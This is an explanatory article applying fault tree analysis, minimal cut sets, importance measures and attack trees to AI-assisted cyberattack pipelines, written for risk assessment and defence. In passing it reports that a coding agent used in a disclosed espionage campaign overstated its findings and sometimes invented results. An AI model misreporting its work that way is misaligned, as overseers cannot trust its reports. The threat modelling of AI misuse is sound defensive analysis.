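# Finding the Limiting Layer of an AI Attack Pipeline with Fault Trees and Minimal Cut Sets

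## Attack pipelines, fault trees and binding constraints

Fault tree analysis is a reliability engineering method for working out which combinations of smaller events can cause an unwanted event. Engineers have used it since the 1960s on missiles, aircraft and nuclear power plants. AI security researchers have begun to apply it to attacks that people carry out with the help of AI, mostly cyberattacks, because most public measurements come from that field. Many things have to work for such an attack to succeed, and researchers hope the method can show which of them is currently the limiting factor.

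### The layers of an attack pipeline

An *attack pipeline* is everything that must work together for an AI-assisted attack to succeed, and its components are its *layers*. One layer is the model, a system such as Claude or GPT that takes in text and produces text. A model by itself cannot open a file or run a command. The *scaffolding*, or harness, is the software around the model that lets it act. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, include in it the standing instructions, the tools the model can call, the way the output of those tools returns to the model, and the trimming of the conversation when it grows too long. The tools are mostly ordinary programs. The compute budget limits the number of steps and attempts. The operators are the people who choose the target, set the system up and check its work. The last layer is the target with its defences, which determines how much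 the other layers have to achieve.

An espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in 2025 had all of these layers. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the operators built an orchestration framework around a commercial coding agent. Their tools were unsophisticated and largely open source, but the orchestration and the volume of work were new. The model tended to overstate its findings and sometimes invented results, so people had to check its output. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI and critical infrastructure, similarly says that how far AI shortens an attacker's work depends on factors outside the model, namely the complexity of the target, access to tools and the skill of the operators.

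### Why a model's score is not the capability of the system

Developers usually report a test result as one number for one model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that every such number depends on both the model and the harness. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the software engineering tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. They also ran three models of similar strength in each of three harnesses on 100 coding tasks. Moving from the barest harness to the fullest raised a model's score by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, while the gap between the best and worst model in any one harness was 2.5 to 5 points.

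*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that the same model found none of nine software flaws in a test target when it worked alone, and all nine in the same target with a framework around it. The researchers had refined the framework against that target over five versions, and they acknowledge that the nine-out-of-nine result does not generalise.

Changing the harness does not always matter this much. Liu and Han ran seven models in three finished products and, as a control, repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard coding tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning an unchanged system. No harness led consistently. Particular pairings of model and harness showed real effects, but their direction depended on the model. One harness trailed its rivals by 8 to 9 points with one model and led a rival by 14 points with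 another.

These results can be reconciled because Zhang and colleagues compared a deliberately bare harness with a full one, whereas Liu and Han compared three products that people already use. Improving a poor harness can matter a great deal, but switching between decent ones often makes hardly any difference. Neither experiment involved attacks, for which the size of the effect may well differ.

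An evaluator therefore has to decide what the test is meant to measure. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) advises trying the same models in several scaffolds if the aim is to evaluate the model, and treating the scaffold as part of what is measured if the aim is to evaluate the deployed system. For risk assessment, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) chooses the whole system, including its tools, scaffolding and interfaces.

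### Layers and stages

An attack also passes through *stages* over time. A widely used scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin has seven: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. In a simpler version from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers first identify targets and weaknesses, then develop and deploy the means of attack, and finally keep their access long enough to achieve an aim such as stealing data.

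Layers and stages are different ways of dividing the same attack. A single stage may depend on the model, the tools and an operator's judgement, and the model may be used in every stage. Much of the research looks for the limit only among stages. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), for example, defines a bottleneck as an attack stage that presents significant hurdles for the attacker. Finding such a bottleneck tells defenders where in the sequence attackers get stuck, but not what the attackers lack at that point, which could be a better model, scaffolding that keeps track of earlier results, money for more attempts, or a less well-defended target.

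In *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026) tried to find where AI models struggle during an attack and why. They studied six models on two simulated intrusions in a test network with no active defender. They looked for subtasks on which a model used unusually many tokens (the units of text providers use to meter usage), attempts or minutes compared with the other models. They then had five other AI models read the complete logs and name the main cause of the trouble. The possible answers included poor planning, faulty execution, failure to adapt, and a fault in the surrounding software, such as the validator, which decides whether a step has worked.

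Subtasks with comparable resource scores received different diagnoses, so the stage alone did not identify the cause. Depending on the setting, 72% to 100% of the judgements also included a contribution from the validator or the framework, which could exist alongside a main cause in the acting model. The layers were not fully separate, because each validator ran on the same model as the agent it checked. Nobody swapped the validator to see whether the agent then got further, so these diagnoses do not prove a cause.

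### Fault trees

An analyst starts a fault tree with a single unwanted outcome, the *top event*, and works downwards, identifying the immediate, necessary and sufficient causes of each event and stopping at *basic events*, which need no further breakdown. Gates connect the levels. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs, and the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do.

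Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, illustrate the OR gate with a valve that has failed closed. The reason may be a hardware failure, a human error or a test in progress, and any one of these is enough. Their AND gate concerns the direct-current power supply on a site with two diesel generators and a battery, where the supply fails only if all three fail. With a plus sign for OR and a dot for AND:

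valve closed = hardware failure + human error + testing

power lost = generator 1 fails · generator 2 fails · battery fails

Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, an introduction for aircraft engineers, gives a rule for choosing between the gates. If an event will by itself cause the next higher event, the analyst uses an OR gate. Otherwise, the analyst works out which events are necessary and sufficient and uses an AND gate. The three failures in the power example form a *minimal cut set*, a set of basic events that together cause the top event, but would not if any one were removed. In the valve example, each cause is a minimal cut set on its own.

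A tree of this kind is a piece of logic, and analysts can use it without any numbers. If they know the probabilities of the basic events, and if these events are independent of one another, they can also calculate upwards. For an AND gate they multiply the probabilities of the inputs. For an OR gate they calculate the chance that none of the inputs occurs and subtract it from one:

P(AND) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

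P(OR) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose each generator has a 10% chance of failing when needed and the battery a 1% chance. The site then loses power with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand.

Vesely and colleagues warn that a fault tree covers only one top event and the faults that the analyst finds credible, not everything that can go wrong. A very general top event makes the analysis unmanageable, while a very specific one makes it too narrow.

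In a fault tree for an attack pipeline, the unwanted outcome is the attacker's success, so the basic events are things that go right for the attacker rather than things that go wrong in a plant, as in an ordinary fault tree. Layers the attack requires go under an AND gate, and alternative ways of meeting the same requirement go under an OR gate.

Bell Telephone Laboratories conceived fault tree analysis in 1962. Boeing then applied it to the Minuteman, an American nuclear missile. Three trees were enough for the whole missile system, one each for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a faulty launch.

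The best-known early use of fault trees was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the first large-scale use of the method to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission directed the three-year project. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), they improved the method but had little data, and the study's summary presented very low accident probabilities with more assurance than the data allowed. An outside review praised the methodology but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and the NRC disavowed the summary. The study had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both contributed to the 1979 accident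 that destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island. Its analysis of what could go wrong held up better than its probability estimates, which matters for AI-assisted attacks because data on them are also thin.

### Binding constraints

The idea of a limiting layer has a precise counterpart in optimisation, the branch of mathematics that looks for the best result within given limits. In a worked example in *Duality and sensitivity analysis* (2021), a set of university lecture slides, two activities in amounts x₁ and x₂ share three limited resources. The task is to make Z as large as possible:

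Z = 3x₁ + 5x₂

x₁ ≤ 4 (resource 1)

2x₂ ≤ 12 (resource 2)

3x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 18 (resource 3)

The best plan is x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 6, which yields Z = 36. It uses only two of the four units of resource 1, so that constraint is *slack*, and raising its limit from 4 to 5 adds nothing. Resource 2 is used up, so its constraint is *binding*, and raising its limit from 12 to 13 increases Z to 37.5. This gain of 1.5 is the constraint's shadow price, which Brown University's *Lecture 10* (2022) defines as the change in the best result when the limit rises by one unit. Resource 3 is also binding, with a shadow price of 1. Raising the limit on resource 2 helps only until it reaches 18, where Z is 45.

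In an attack pipeline, the binding constraint is the layer or stage whose improvement would most increase the pipeline's overall success, with everything else unchanged. As in the example, it depends on the system's current state, and if one layer improves enough, another becomes the limit. This may be why changing the harness mattered so much when the original harness was bare and so little between finished products. Ranking the layers is difficult because a shadow price refers to one more unit of a resource, and there is no obvious unit for a better model or a more skilled operator. Anyone who ranks them has to choose how large an improvement in each layer to compare.

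Zhang and colleagues use "binding constraint" in another sense. They argue that, on long tasks and among models of comparable strength, scores often vary at least as much across harnesses as across models. In their experiment, the variance across harnesses was 7.8 times the variance across models. But variance depends on which harnesses and models are tested. A team that already has the best harness in the set gains nothing by switching to another one in it, even if the variance is large.

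A layer can be necessary without being binding. Suppose an attack has three necessary and independent events, with invented probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The attack succeeds with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162. Making one of the likely events certain raises this only to 0.18, whereas making the unlikely event certain raises it to 0.81. All three events are inputs to the same AND gate, so the difference comes only from their probabilities. Reliability engineers make such comparisons with *importance measures*, which rank basic events by how much they affect the probability of the top event.

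The experts in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reasoned similarly about the stages of an attack. They estimated a 50% baseline chance of success at the execution stage, and took this as a sign that execution is not usually the major bottleneck for these attackers. Where the baseline was 70%, they thought AI had little room to help. They judged lateral movement, the spread from one machine to others in the same network, to be a real obstacle, but one that depends far more on the target's architecture than on the attacker's sophistication. When lateral movement is the hard stage, the limiting layer is therefore the target.

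### What evaluators and defenders would do with the answer

The limiting layer determines what evaluators should test. If scaffolding is the limit, an isolated evaluation can understate what a better-equipped system would do, because it runs a model on separate tasks and usually in simple scaffolding. If the target's defences are the limit, a rise in the model's score may have little effect on real attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues similarly complain that defenders cannot tell from a high score on a reverse-engineering exercise which protection to invest in.

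The binding layer also determines which changes to watch for. Some governance proposals would restrict access to the strongest models. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* considers the defence that effective scaffolding takes expertise, so the typical attacker has nothing without a frontier model. It replies that the policy's targets, state-aligned groups and organised criminals, have that expertise, and that scaffolds become a commodity once someone publishes them. Both sides could be right, because the binding layer may differ between attackers. In that case, the release of a stronger model and the release of a better public scaffold would each matter, but for different groups.

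Where a safeguard has an effect depends on how the layers combine. In the optimisation example, cutting resource 1 from four units to three does not change the result, because the best plan uses only two, but a cut to either of the other resources lowers it. Under an AND gate with independent inputs, halving any one of the probabilities halves the attacker's chance of success, whether that probability was 0.9 or 0.2. A defender who protects only the binding layer is therefore assuming that attackers have enough to spare in the other layers to absorb a loss there.

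## How minimal cut sets and importance measures single out a limiting part

Real fault trees have many gates, and the same basic event often appears in several places, so analysts write the tree as a set of equations and simplify them until only the minimal cut sets remain. They then use probabilities to rank the events in those sets. The 1981 handbook by Vesely and colleagues is still the standard account of both steps, and it became the leading technical source on the method, according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002).

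### From a tree to its minimal cut sets

One tree in the 1981 handbook has three basic events, A, B and C, and five gates. T is the top event, and E1 to E4 are the events in between:

T = E1 · E2

E1 = A + E3

E2 = C + E4

E3 = B + C

E4 = A · B

As before, a plus sign means OR and a dot means AND. The expressions follow Boolean algebra, the algebra of statements that are either true or false. Brackets expand as in ordinary arithmetic, but two other rules are specific to Boolean algebra. An event combined with itself is just that event, so C · C = C. And if C is enough by itself, a longer combination that includes C adds nothing, so C + A · C = C, which is called the law of absorption.

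The analyst starts at the top, substitutes for E1 and E2, and expands:

T = (A + E3) · (C + E4) = A·C + E3·C + A·E4 + E3·E4

Substituting for E3 gives

T = A·C + B·C + C·C + A·E4 + B·E4 + C·E4

Here C·C becomes C, which then absorbs every other term containing C:

T = C + A·E4 + B·E4

Once A·B replaces E4, both of the remaining products shrink to A·B:

T = C + A·B

The minimal cut sets are therefore {C} and {A, B}. Vesely and colleagues illustrate this result with a reactor that receives water from two parallel pumps through a single valve. C is the valve failing closed, and A and B are the pumps failing to run. The reactor gets no water if the valve closes or both pumps stop. Vesely and colleagues acknowledge that this is obvious from a sketch of the pipes, but the combinations are much less obvious in a larger system.

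Different fault trees can express the same logic, and they all reduce to the same minimal cut sets. Two analysts who draw the same system differently should therefore get the same list, provided neither makes a mistake.

Reducing the tree also prevents a numerical error. Calculating probabilities gate by gate assumes that each gate's inputs are independent, which is false if one event feeds several gates. Ruijters and Stoelinga (2015), in *Fault tree analysis*, a survey of more than 150 papers, give the extreme case of an AND gate whose two inputs are the same event, with a probability of 0.1. Multiplying the inputs gives 0.01, but the correct answer is 0.1. Suppose that in the water system each pump has a 10% chance of failing and the valve has a 1% chance. Calculating through the five original gates gives about a 0.4% chance of losing the water, whereas the reduced expression gives the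 correct figure of about 2%.

### Minimal path sets

The same equation also shows how to prevent the top event. If a prime marks an event that does not occur, negating both sides turns every OR into an AND and every AND into an OR:

T′ = C′ · (A′ + B′) = A′·C′ + B′·C′

The minimal path sets are {A, C} and {B, C}. Water is certain to flow if the valve stays open and either pump 1 or pump 2 runs. An analyst can get the same sets from the diagram by swapping the AND and OR gates, replacing each event with its non-occurrence, and finding the minimal cut sets of this *dual* tree.

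A path set must include at least one event from every cut set, because otherwise some cut set could still occur in full. An example in *BFL* (2022), a paper on a logic for querying fault trees, has two minimal cut sets of two events each, with no event in common. It therefore has four minimal path sets, one for each way of picking one event from each pair. When the top event is an attacker's success, as in attack trees, each cut set is a combination of events that lets the attacker succeed, and a defender can stop the attacker by preventing every event in any one path set.

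### Finding the cut sets of large trees

Analysts can reduce a small tree by hand. The first computer program for the job, PREP, had an option that tried every single event, then every pair, then every group of three, and this took far too long when the sets were large. MOCUS replaced it in 1972. As *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) describes the procedure, MOCUS starts with a table that has one cell, the top event, and keeps replacing gates with their inputs. The inputs of an AND gate go into the same row. An OR gate creates a new row for each alternative. When only basic events are left, the program removes the redundant rows. For the water system, the table develops like this:

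| Step | Rows in the table |
|---|---|
| Start | {T} |
| Replace T (AND) | {E1, E2} |
| Replace E1 (OR) | {A, E2}, {E3, E2} |
| Replace E3 (OR) | {A, E2}, {B, E2}, {C, E2} |
| Replace E2 (OR) | {A, C}, {A, E4}, {B, C}, {B, E4}, {C}, {C, E4} |
| Replace E4 (AND) | {A, C}, {A, B}, {B, C}, {A, B}, {C}, {A, B, C} |
| Remove redundant rows | {C}, {A, B} |

If no event appears twice in the tree, the rows are minimal without filtering. Another program, MICSUP, works from the bottom up. Ruijters and Stoelinga note that this usually produces larger intermediate expressions but also yields the minimal cut sets of every gate.

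The number of minimal cut sets can grow exponentially with the size of the tree, and no method avoids this. If a process has twenty necessary steps and two ways of completing each, the tree has only 40 basic events but 2²⁰ minimal cut sets, or more than a million. Vesely and colleagues mention a real tree with 299 basic events and 324 gates that had over 64 million. There can be far fewer path sets. The twenty-step process has only twenty, because blocking both ways of completing any one step stops the whole process.

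The usual remedy is to discard cut sets above a certain size. The Reactor Safety Study kept only single events and pairs when it calculated the effect of independent failures. The justification is that larger sets are much less likely: if each part fails about once in a thousand demands, a pair fails together about once in a million and a group of three about once in a billion. But the analyst cannot tell how much probability the discarded sets contained. The justification also depends on failures being rare. Three events with probabilities of 0.9 occur together 73% of the time. The experts who estimated the stages of a cyberattack in the previous section used figures of 50% and 70%, so in a tree for an attack, a long cut set may be far more likely than a short one.

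Other methods store the tree more compactly. In a binary decision diagram, each node stands for one basic event and has two branches, one for when the event occurs and one for when it does not. Every path ends in a 1 if the top event occurs and a 0 if it does not. These diagrams are usually faster than the classical methods, but their size depends on the order of the events. One tree in the survey gives a diagram of 13 nodes in one order and 9 in another, and even checking whether an order is the best is computationally hard. Ruijters and Stoelinga doubt a published claim that one such method takes time proportional to the number of basic events, since the list of cut sets can be exponentially long.

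Engineers have also used model checkers, which search all possible behaviours of a system model for one that breaks a stated rule. The analyst adds possible component failures to the model and states what safe behaviour is. *Automatic Generation of Minimal Cut Sets* (Kromodimoeljo and Lindsay, 2015) describes how the checker then finds the cut sets. It first finds a sequence of events that breaks the rule, and the failures in that sequence form a cut set. It then looks for a violation that needs only some of those failures. If there is none, the set is minimal, and the checker excludes it and repeats the search until no violation remains. With earlier tools, analysts often had to rewrite the model or the rule by hand after each set. One of the paper's two search strategies finds the sets in order of size, so an analyst who stops early already has the smallest ones. The paper tests the method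 on the hydraulic system of the Airbus A320, with eleven possible component failures.

"Cut set" has a slightly different meaning in this method. For Vesely and colleagues, the top event occurs whenever all the events in a cut set occur. Kromodimoeljo and Lindsay instead call a cut set a collection of failures that *could* lead to a system failure. *Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems* (2017), which uses a checking tool called xSAP, likewise treats the faults as insufficient by themselves. The outcome may also depend on what else the system is doing at the time.

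### What a list of cut sets leaves open

A list of minimal cut sets identifies every event that contributes to the top event, but gives little idea of how much each one matters. A longer example from the 1981 handbook illustrates this. A pump fills a tank, a pressure switch stops the pump when the tank is full, and a timer serves as a backup. The top event is a rupture of the tank after pumping has started. The tree reduces to five minimal cut sets:

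| Minimal cut set | Probability | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Relay K2, which powers the pump motor | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 86% |
| The tank itself | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 14% |
| Pressure switch and timer relay | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | under 0.1% |
| Pressure switch and relay K1 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | under 0.1% |
| Pressure switch and starting switch | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | under 0.1% |

The pressure switch is in three of the five sets and is one of the two parts most likely to fail, with a probability of one in ten thousand. Yet the sets that contain it account for less than 0.1% of the risk, because the switch can cause a rupture only if something else also fails. So neither an event's probability nor the number of cut sets it appears in is a safe guide to its importance. When Vesely and colleagues gave this system to students, the most common mistake was to go straight from the rupture to the pressure switch, and so miss relay K2.

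They thought the design's more serious error was that it monitored the controls rather than the pressure, so their main recommendation was to fit a relief valve and remove the timer rather than improve any of the parts in the table. A ranking covers only the events already in the tree.

### Four importance measures

Let Q be the probability of the top event and qᵢ the probability of basic event i. Q(1ᵢ) is the probability of the top event if i is certain to occur, and Q(0ᵢ) is its probability if i cannot occur. If the basic events are independent, then

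Q = qᵢ · Q(1ᵢ) + (1 − qᵢ) · Q(0ᵢ)

On a graph of Q against qᵢ, with all the other probabilities fixed, this is a straight line. Its slope is the measure that the mathematician Zygmund William Birnbaum proposed in 1969:

Birnbaum = ∂Q/∂qᵢ = Q(1ᵢ) − Q(0ᵢ)

This measure gives the change in the probability of the top event per unit change in the probability of event i, which makes it very close to the shadow price in the previous section. Haugen and Rausand point out in their lecture slides, *Importance of Basic Events*, that the result depends only on the rest of the tree and not on the event's own probability, which some may regard as a weakness.

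Two other measures are ratios:

Risk achievement worth = Q(1ᵢ) / Q

Risk reduction worth = Q / Q(0ᵢ)

Risk achievement worth is the factor by which risk would grow if an event became certain, and risk reduction worth is the factor by which it would fall if the event became impossible. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) recommends risk reduction worth for choosing which improvements to make to a plant, and risk achievement worth for deciding which parts most need maintenance to stay as reliable as they are.

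The fourth measure, Fussell-Vesely, uses the cut sets directly:

Fussell-Vesely = P(at least one minimal cut set containing i has occurred, given that the top event has occurred)

For rare events, analysts approximate the Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) of event i by adding up the probabilities of the cut sets that contain i and dividing by Q. The shares in the pressure tank table were calculated this way. *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs* (Laitonen and Niemelä, 2014) relates FV to risk reduction worth (RRW) by the formula RRW = 1/(1 − FV), so both measures give the same ranking. The formula is exact if FV is defined as the fraction of the risk that disappears when the event becomes impossible, and approximate under the definition above.

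*A Hybrid Real-Time Framework for Efficient Fussell-Vesely Importance Evaluation* (2024) calls Fussell-Vesely the most commonly used measure in fault trees. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* reports that analysts in American nuclear regulation commonly use Fussell-Vesely and risk achievement worth, and use Birnbaum's measure only occasionally.

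### Three barriers

Suppose an accident happens only if three independent barriers all fail, and their failure probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. These values are much higher than an engineer would tolerate, but they make the differences easy to see. The tree is a single AND gate with one minimal cut set, and the probability of an accident is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09.

The Birnbaum value of each barrier is the product of the other two probabilities. For barrier 3, it is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

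| Event | Probability | Birnbaum | Risk achievement worth | Fussell-Vesely | Risk reduction worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 1 fails | 0.9 | 0.10 | 1.11 | 1 | infinite |
| Barrier 2 fails | 0.5 | 0.18 | 2 | 1 | infinite |
| Barrier 3 fails | 0.2 | 0.45 | 5 | 1 | infinite |

The Fussell-Vesely measure is the same for all three barriers, because every accident involves the only cut set and all three belong to it. Risk reduction worth is also the same for all three, because an accident becomes impossible if any one barrier is perfect. Birnbaum's measure and risk achievement worth are both highest for barrier 3, which is currently the barrier that usually prevents the accident. If barrier 3 were certain to fail, the probability of an accident would rise from 0.09 to 0.45.

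The cut set shows that the accident requires all three failures, but further analysis of the logic can't show which one is limiting. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe a version of Birnbaum's measure that needs no probabilities. It counts the combinations of working and failed parts in which changing one part would change the outcome. The count is two out of eight for each barrier, so this measure doesn't distinguish them either. Identifying the limiting barrier requires probabilities, or at least their order.

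Finding the binding constraint of an attack pipeline also requires a measure of what happens when an event becomes more likely, such as risk achievement worth. Fussell-Vesely and risk reduction worth suit safety engineers, who usually want to know what to make less likely. Birnbaum's measure works in both directions because the slope it measures is constant.

The limit can shift, as in the optimisation example. If barrier 3 becomes more likely to fail, its Birnbaum value stays at 0.45 while the values of the other two rise. If barrier 3's failure probability rises to 0.6, barrier 2 has a value of 0.54, so barrier 2 is now the limit.

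Uncertainty has the same effect, since an analyst who puts barrier 3 at 0.2 when the true value is 0.6 will name the wrong barrier. Haugen and Rausand suggest starting with rough estimates, calculating the Birnbaum values, and then spending most of the effort on better data for the events with high values. This works in the example because barrier 3 has the highest Birnbaum value under the wrong estimate, so the analyst would look for better data on the mistaken probability first. Vesely and colleagues also describe repeating the calculation many times, with each probability drawn at random from its plausible range. The analyst could then record how often each barrier came first.

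### Adding a bypass

Now suppose there is also a bypass, an independent event with a probability of 0.05 that causes the accident whether or not the barriers work. The tree then has a second minimal cut set, containing only the bypass, and the probability of an accident rises to 1 − (1 − 0.09)(1 − 0.05) = 0.1355.

| Event | Probability | Birnbaum | Risk achievement worth | Fussell-Vesely | Risk reduction worth |
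|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 1 fails | 0.9 | 0.095 | 1.07 | 0.66 | 2.71 |
| Barrier 2 fails | 0.5 | 0.171 | 1.63 | 0.66 | 2.71 |
| Barrier 3 fails | 0.2 | 0.428 | 3.52 | 0.66 | 2.71 |
| Bypass | 0.05 | 0.910 | 7.38 | 0.37 | 1.51 |

The measures now disagree. The bypass is the least likely of the four events, but it ranks first by Birnbaum's measure and by risk achievement worth because it can cause the top event by itself. It ranks last by Fussell-Vesely and risk reduction worth, behind the three barriers, which are still tied. Both rankings are correct. A safety engineer who could eliminate one event should perfect any one of the barriers, which would leave a risk of 0.05, rather than close the bypass, which would leave 0.09. But if the probability of one event rose by a fixed amount, the risk would increase most if that event were the bypass.

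Whether the bypass is the limiting part depends on how far each probability can realistically move. Q is linear in each probability, so if only one event's probability changes, multiplying that change by the event's Birnbaum value gives the exact change in Q. Raising the bypass probability from 0.05 to 0.10 adds 0.0455 to Q, while raising barrier 3's from 0.2 to 0.6 adds 0.171. If those are the changes that are possible, barrier 3 is still the limiting part, even though its Birnbaum value is less than half the bypass's. For an attack pipeline, estimating those changes is harder than calculating Birnbaum values.

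The same named measure can also rank parts differently depending on how it is defined. Ruijters and Stoelinga define the Fussell-Vesely measure as the probability that an event has occurred, given the top event, whether or not it belonged to a cut set that occurred in full. Without the bypass, the three barriers tie as before. With the bypass, they score 0.96, 0.82 and 0.70, the reverse of the Birnbaum order. Barrier 1 comes first simply because it has nearly always failed, including in accidents that the bypass caused. Counting barrier failures in past accidents would lead to the same mistake.

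Analysts often estimate the probability of the top event by adding up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets, which ignores the chance that two occur together. In the bypass example, this gives 0.14 instead of 0.1355, which is close enough. With ten independent cut sets of probability 0.1 each, however, it gives 1, when the true value is about 0.65. The shortcut was designed for rare failures, so a tree with likely events needs the exact calculation.

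### Common-cause failures

All of these calculations assume that the basic events are independent. A *common-cause failure* is a set of failures with a single origin. Vesely and colleagues give the examples of an operator who miscalibrates every sensor, and a broken steam line that disables all the instruments in a control panel. Such a cause matters most if it can trigger every event in a minimal cut set, because it can then cause the top event by itself.

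The handbook recommends searching for common causes in several steps. The analyst first lists the ways parts can be connected, such as a shared manufacturer, location, energy source, maintenance routine or operator. The handbook has thirteen such categories. The analyst then labels every part in each category and picks out the minimal cut sets whose members all have the same label, for example because they are all in the same room. The last step, which is the hardest and slowest, is to decide which of these sets are a real concern, using past incidents, calculations or engineering judgement. Software can do the matching, but it cannot find common causes from the tree alone because they are not in it.

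If a common cause is likely enough to matter, the analyst adds it to the tree as a basic event of its own. Take a part P and its spare S, which fail separately with a probability of 0.01 each. Both must fail, so the probability is 0.0001. Now add a manufacturing defect D that disables both. Each part now fails either for its own reasons or because of D:

(P + D) · (S + D) = P·S + D

The defect is now a minimal cut set with one member. Even if its probability is only 0.001, the total is about 0.0011, eleven times the original figure. Likewise, a common cause that defeats all three barriers has the same effect on the tree as the bypass, and with a probability of 0.05 it produces the same table. An analyst who overlooks the common cause will name barrier 3 as the most critical event, when the common cause ranks first by Birnbaum's measure.

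When dependence is less absolute than this, analysts can convert the tree into a Bayesian network, a model in which the probability of each event may depend on which other events have occurred. Ruijters and Stoelinga note that analysts can also use such a network to infer the most likely causes of a known failure. But the network requires analysts to supply many more probabilities.

Without that information, even the basic figures are uncertain. If we know only that the three barriers fail 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, the probability of an accident could be anything from 0, if the three never fail together, to 0.2, if the other two always fail when barrier 3 does. Vesely and colleagues therefore advise that when every cut set has at least two members and dependence is strong, the results are useful for comparisons but not as absolute values.

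Assuming independence can also rank the barriers wrongly. Suppose barrier 2 always fails when barrier 3 fails, although each still fails as often as before, and barrier 1 remains independent. The probability of an accident is now 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Under independence, barrier 2 was the second most important, and its certain failure would have doubled the risk. Now its certain failure would change nothing, because it never stops an accident that barrier 3 has let through, so it ranks last, behind barrier 1. Tests of each barrier by itself could not have detected this difference, because the individual probabilities are the same in both cases.

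## Attack trees and the published cut set analysis of AI agents

An attacker can study the defences and choose another way in, unlike the pumps and valves in the previous section, which fail regardless of what the analyst does. Security researchers adopted the AND and OR gates of fault trees in the 1990s, but had to change some of the calculations. *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* (Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga, 2021) traces the idea to the "threat logic trees" that Weiss introduced in 1991.

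### Attack trees

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999), a magazine article for programmers, puts the attacker's goal at the root of a tree and the ways of reaching it below. In its main example, the goal is to open a safe. A burglar can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly in the first place, and these alternatives sit under an OR node. Eavesdropping, one way to learn the combination, is an AND node because the burglar must be listening and the owner must say the combination aloud.

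The analyst then gives each leaf a value and works upwards. If the values are costs, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child and an AND node takes the sum of its children's costs, so the root's value is the cost of the cheapest attack. For a burglar without special equipment, this is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. Schneier then supposes that the owner pays this person more, which raises the bribe to $80,000. The bribe is no longer the binding constraint, because the burglar can switch to threats, which cost only $60,000.

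Schneier also analyses PGP, a program for encrypting email. Users argued about whether its keys should have 1,024 or 2,048 bits. But the tree contains many easier ways to read a message than breaking the key, such as accessing it on the victim's computer, so key length was a slack constraint in optimisation terms.

Which branches matter depends on the attacker's money, skill, access and willingness to take risks. Organised criminals might bribe someone, for example, but a bored graduate student is unlikely to. Schneier concedes that the analyst may have forgotten an attack, and recommends giving the tree to other people to extend, possibly over several months.

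### What an attack tree means

In *Foundations of Attack Trees*, Mauw and Oostdijk give these diagrams an exact meaning. They define an attack as a collection of steps from the bottom of the tree, and the meaning of the tree as the set of all its attacks. Their example, a tree for getting a free lunch, reduces to six attacks, one of which is to order a meal and leave through the bathroom window. The meaning does not depend on the tree's layout or the order in which the steps happen. Two trees with the same attacks are equivalent, and two rewriting rules are enough to turn either into the other.

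Budde and colleagues show that attack trees and fault trees are mathematically the same as long as the order of events doesn't matter. In an attack tree, the minimal cut sets are the smallest sets of steps that achieve the attacker's goal. *How hard can it be?* (2024) applies this analysis to a campaign documented in the catalogue of MITRE, an American research organisation. The tree for the entry stage has three minimal cut sets, two with a single step and one with two steps. Attack trees cover only the attacker's actions, but extensions called attack-defence trees add the defender's.

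Mauw and Oostdijk also worked out when an analyst can calculate a value from the bottom of the tree up. The cost of the cheapest attack meets their conditions, but the cost of defending against every attack doesn't. Suppose an attack requires step A and either step B or step C, and blocking these steps costs 5, 4 and 4 respectively. The possible attacks are {A, B} and {A, C}. Choosing the cheaper block for each attack and adding the costs gives 4 + 4 = 8, but working up the tree gives the smaller of 5 and 4 + 4, which is 5.

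The lower figure is correct here because blocking A once stops both attacks. A defender can avoid counting A twice by comparing the minimal path sets, {A} and {B, C}, instead of considering each attack separately.

### When an opponent chooses the route

Suppose a top event requires one step with a probability of 0.7 and at least one of two others, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. In a fault tree with independent events, the chance that at least one of those two occurs is 0.65, so the top event has a probability of 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455. Budde and colleagues point out that analysts of attack trees usually assume instead that the attacker picks the most promising option, so the OR gate takes the larger probability and the result is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

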